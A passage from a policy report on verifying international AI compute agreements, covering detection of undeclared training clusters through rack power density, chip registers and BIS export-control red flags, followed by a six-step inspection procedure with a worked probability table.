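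The first argument is strongest against detection from outside. An inspector inside the building could hardly miss those 5,000 H100s, which would fill 157 racks at four servers per rack. But the hard part is choosing which building to inspect, and that happens before the inspector goes in.

Chip tracking has its own gap, the chips already sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but the facilities it has identified house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking for large sites and used public sources, so governments with access to sales records should do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement puts every new chip under control, the search for hidden sites has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. They also find that as the clusters of concern get smaller, this search fails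 before chip tracking does.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence. Two are the network and power devices described earlier, and the others are security features in the chips, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and inspections for undeclared clusters as supplementary, because an evader can get around them. These methods can still make evasion riskier. For example, someone who builds a data center underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few experienced companies, whose staff could report it. The analysis covers thousands of chips running for months, so little of it applies to one or two racks.

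The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Scher and Thiergart think an agreement would benefit from monitoring both data centers and chips. They also think that watching data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where fewer people are trying to cheat. The worked example supports their order of priority for agreements between rival states. A sign that triples a very small chance of AI training is a poor way to search the world's buildings, but checking for it takes almost no effort once sales records have identified a building.

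### Power capacity in American export controls

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls on AI chips. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) treats a site's power capacity as a reason for suspicion in two opposite ways.

One of the 11 red flags in the BIS guidance is a data center that can't confirm that it has the power, cooling or space to run the chips it is buying. If it has too little capacity, the chips may be going somewhere else. BIS also tells exporters that sites of 10 MW or more "merit additional scrutiny", since they could give a country of concern access to many chips for training. It includes this advice in a list of checks and doesn't call a large site a red flag in itself.

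BIS doesn't mention rack density. Its 10 MW figure is for a whole site, and the eight AI racks in the earlier example would bring their hall to only 2.24 MW. But the red flag about missing capacity suggests a good use for density readings. If sales records show that a company received a GB200 rack and no rack in its building has ever drawn more than 8 kW, the inspector should ask where the GB200 rack is.

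### An order of work

The easiest checks should come first. The procedure below assumes an agreement that bans some training and requires owners to register AI clusters. The inspector can do the first five steps with records, meter data and answers from the operator.

1. Set a baseline from neighbouring racks, or from the latest survey if there are no readings yet. Stop using density if dense racks are normal in that hall, as in a new building for AI tenants, and ask for a chip inventory instead.

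2. Collect several weeks of readings for every rack and check that they add up to the hall's total. If they do and no rack stands out, density gives no reason to continue. A tip or a purchase record still might, because a cluster above the 16-H100 limit can fit in racks that draw ordinary amounts of power.

3. Compare the building with the register, including the number and type of chips. If everything matches, close the search for undeclared hardware and leave the checks on its use to whoever monitors registered sites. No such register exists yet, and public lists are a poor substitute. The Federation of American Scientists warns that their completeness varies, and Epoch AI expects some data centers to be too obscure for any news report or database, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A building's absence from a public list is therefore not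 suspicious.

4. Ask the operator what the rack is for, and request purchase orders, photographs of the server labels and usage records. Stop if the equipment can't train AI models, or if customers' requests account for nearly all the computing. An honest owner who forgot to register should do so, but that doesn't require a search for secret training.

5. Look for a second sign that the innocent explanation wouldn't also produce. A high electricity bill adds almost nothing, because any dense rack causes one. Weeks of heavy traffic between racks, regular checkpoints or a report from an employee would add much more. If none of these turns up, suspend the case and keep the readings for comparison.

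6. Inspect the building at short notice, count the chips and compare the scheduler's logs with the operator's account. Close the case if the chips and their working hours are accounted for.

If an inspection leaves the matter unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification to a closer investigation, and then to more intrusive checks, such as reading the operator's code. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. That would stop any violation on those machines, but it would be expensive for an innocent company.

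The next table shows the procedure applied to 10,000 halls, one of which hides training. It is based on the earlier figures for density and registration, and on the assumptions that 90% of innocent operators can document what their racks do and that a quarter of evaders pass with false records. The second sign appears in 10% of the remaining innocent halls and 70% of the remaining guilty ones.

| After this step | Innocent halls left | Expected number of guilty halls left | Chance that a remaining hall is guilty |
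|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 9,999 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dense rack found | 2,400 | 0.8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Register checked | 1,260 | 0.8 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Explanation checked | 126 | 0.6 | 1 in 210 |
| Second sign found | 13 | 0.42 | 1 in 30 |

For the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, this would mean roughly 13 to 39 inspections, close to the number New START allowed. Density reduces the number of innocent halls by a factor of about four, and the two later checks, the operator's records and the second sign, each reduce it by a factor of ten.

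The procedure would miss more than half of the hidden clusters, because 20% have no dense rack, another 20% have convincing false records, and 18% show no second sign. Inspectors could find some of these by visiting a few closed cases at random each year, including halls where no rack stood out. Evaders could not then rely on low density or good paperwork to keep inspectors away.
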